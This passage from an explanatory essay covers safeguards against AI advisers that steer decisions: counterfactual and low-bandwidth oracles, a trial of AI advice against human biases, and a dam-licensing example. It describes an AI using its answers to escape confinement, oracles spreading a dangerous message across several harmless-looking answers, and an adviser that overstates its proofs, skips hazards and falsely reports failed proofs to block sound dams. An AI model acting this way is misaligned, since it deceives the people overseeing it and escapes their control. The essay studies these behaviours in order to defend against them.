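Weakening the evidence is an unattractive remedy because it also gives less information to people who would have read it correctly. Jain finds three alternatives. If everyone accepts that an unfavourable result can only lower the probability, the whole truth is the best thing to publish in this example. A decision rule written in advance has much the same effect. Extra trust in the researcher also works. The politician's account fits only a third better than the truth, so a voter who rejects any rival account that doesn't fit twice as well will not be misled by it.

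Making the politician file interpretations before the results appear does not help if the politician can file several. One can suit favourable results and another unfavourable ones, and the voter will adopt whichever fits the results better. A team that asks its AI to commit to an interpretation should accept only one, covering every possible result. The team's beliefs must then average out to its prior across the possible results, so the AI cannot raise them in every case.

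### Two designs for an oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the AI's incentive to steer decisions. They assume an extremely capable AI that would use its answers to escape confinement if it could, and propose two kinds of oracle that would gain nothing by trying.

Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, scores the answer and rewards the AI. At all other times the AI gets nothing and shuts down before people read what it wrote. Its reward is

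R = I × S(F, o),

where *o* is the answer, *F* is the true value, and *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The score S is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of *F*, as with −(*F* − *o*)². The best answer is therefore the value to expect if nobody reads it.

In one experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, since a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. An oracle scored on published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, because the company would then earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. This removes the incentive to choose a forecast for its effect on profits, but the forecast is wrong about what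 happens once people read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that this inaccuracy is an advantage for warnings, which should help people prevent what they describe.

The low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a short list that people have judged safe. It must also optimize only for its next answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless. Two oracles that each send 5 bits could combine their answers into a dangerous 10-bit message, unless people can check and reward one answer before asking for the next.

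Both designs limit how much the AI can explain, since it answers only with a number or a choice from a list, but neither supplies the questions. The counterfactual oracle needs a question so exact that a machine can score the answer. Asking it whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after the AI's answer is erased. The low-bandwidth oracle needs people to write the list of possible answers, which already settles much of the question. Armstrong acknowledged this limitation in *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions for such oracles.

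Giammona entered a question that fits certificates well. It asks the counterfactual oracle to prove an important theorem, which people still choose, and a program such as Lean would score the proof. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who reads it, so the answer stays right after publication.

Another entrant proposed asking the oracle to predict which posts on a research forum would be the best if nobody saw its answer. A committee could choose questions in a similar way, by asking the AI which ones it would choose next month without the AI's answer, and choosing them itself whenever the answer is erased. The answer is then a forecast of the baseline, so following it should add little residual influence. The committee would save time but get only ideas it would have had anyway, and if other AIs already advise it, the forecast includes their influence.

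*Problems with counterfactual oracles* objects that the automatic scoring system must withstand a very capable AI, and that the AI may care about its future copies as well as its current question. Armstrong replies in *Oracle paper* that designers choose the reward and can limit it to one question. But an AI trained on a reward may come to care about other things. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they keep the AI from considering the consequences of its answers, and the versions people know how to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build.

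The Scientist AI design continues this approach. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor whose training never uses the effects of its answers, not even to choose between versions of the model. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that this removes the predictor's incentive to manipulate people or conceal information. Removing that incentive would not prevent all unintentional steering, such as when Fujimura's agent chose topics that resembled its own working conditions.

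### When the advice helps

All these procedures restrict an AI's influence, and some of that influence is good. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial that the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that studies decisions, ran in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. The trial tested four biases. Participants either had no AI, could click for AI advice, saw the advice by default, or talked to an AI that only encouraged them to reflect.

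| Bias | Measure | No AI | Advice shown by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Extra people who kept a worse meeting room because they had already paid more for it | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra people who switched to a less reliable route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Shift in the median estimate of daily US births after seeing a random high number instead of a low one | About 24,000 | About 2,000 |
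| Decoy | Fall in the share choosing the cheap subscription after the seller added a plainly inferior option | About 10 points | About 30 points |

The AI reduced three biases and tripled the fourth. In the decoy task, it could identify the trick and still recommend the option it favoured. The AI that encouraged reflection did not clearly reduce any of the four biases, so leaving the thinking to people is not necessarily better.

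The figures are uncertain because 30% of people who saw advice by default dropped out, compared with 6% of those without an AI. BIT calculates that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. The benefits also didn't last, since people who had used the AI showed the same biases as everyone else on new questions without it. Still, an institution that bars its AI from explaining anything may lose useful help, especially on problems with a known right answer.

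### Licensing a dam

A board that licenses dams uses an AI adviser whose goal is to get licences granted. Of every 100 applications, 60 are for sound dams. The other 40 dams each have one weakness: 8 would slide on their foundations, 8 would fail in an earthquake, 16 would overflow in an extreme flood, and 8 would erode from inside along a buried pipe. The board licenses a dam if it is at least 70% likely to be sound. Suppose the AI can prove any true safety claim, and the computer models match the real dams.

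With no safeguards, the AI recommends examining sliding and earthquakes, proves that a dam withstands both where it can, and reports that "the dam's structural safety now has a mathematical proof". The proofs succeed for 84 dams, and the board licenses all of them. Of these, 60 (71%) are sound and 24 are weak.

The board then fixes its questions and its rule before any proof arrives. It will license only dams proven safe against sliding, earthquakes and a flood of 3,000 cubic metres per second. The AI can no longer leave out floods. But the flood figure comes from an old study, and newer records suggest 3,400. Of the 16 dams that are weak against floods, 6 can withstand 3,000 but not 3,400. The board licenses 74 dams, of which 14 are weak.

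Next, also before any proof arrives, an engineer who has not read the AI's account explains the three bare statements. The AI had described the flood proof as showing that "the dam will not overflow". The engineer writes that the proof covers floods up to 3,000 and that this figure is out of date. The board changes the figure to 3,400, which leaves 68 licences and 8 weak dams.

Finally, the board hires an adviser from another company and pays it a fee only when a question it adds reveals a weakness. The new adviser asks about erosion in half of the applications, and the number of weak dams with a licence falls to 4. If it secretly shared the first adviser's aim, it would never mention erosion and the number would stay at 8.

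| Safeguards in place | Dams licensed | Weak dams among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 24 |
| Fixed questions and rule | 74 | 14 |
| The same, with an independent explanation | 68 | 8 |
| The same, with an opposed question-setter | 64 | 4 |

These gains require extra work and money. The AI has to prove more claims for each dam, the engineer and the other company must be paid, and the board must reject far-fetched questions from an adviser that profits from refusals.

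| Choice | Without safeguards | With all three |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazards to examine | The AI | The board and the opposed adviser |
| Which proofs together count as "safe" | The AI | The board |
| What the board reads about each statement | The AI's account | The engineer's account first |
| Where to drill when measuring the rock | The AI, if it plans the survey | The AI, if it plans the survey |
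| Whether to submit a proof it has found | The AI | The AI |

The new rule in the last row lets the AI block any sound dam by claiming that it found no proof. If it did this to 10 of the 60 sound dams, their owners would lose their licences and the board would see only 10 failed searches. An AI that favoured one construction company could use this against the company's competitors. The board could give failed cases to another AI or to human engineers, which works if they can find the missing proofs. An AI that wants weak dams licensed has less influence, because it can't prove a false claim. But it can still survey the strongest rock, or leave out erosion in the half of the applications where nobody else raises it.
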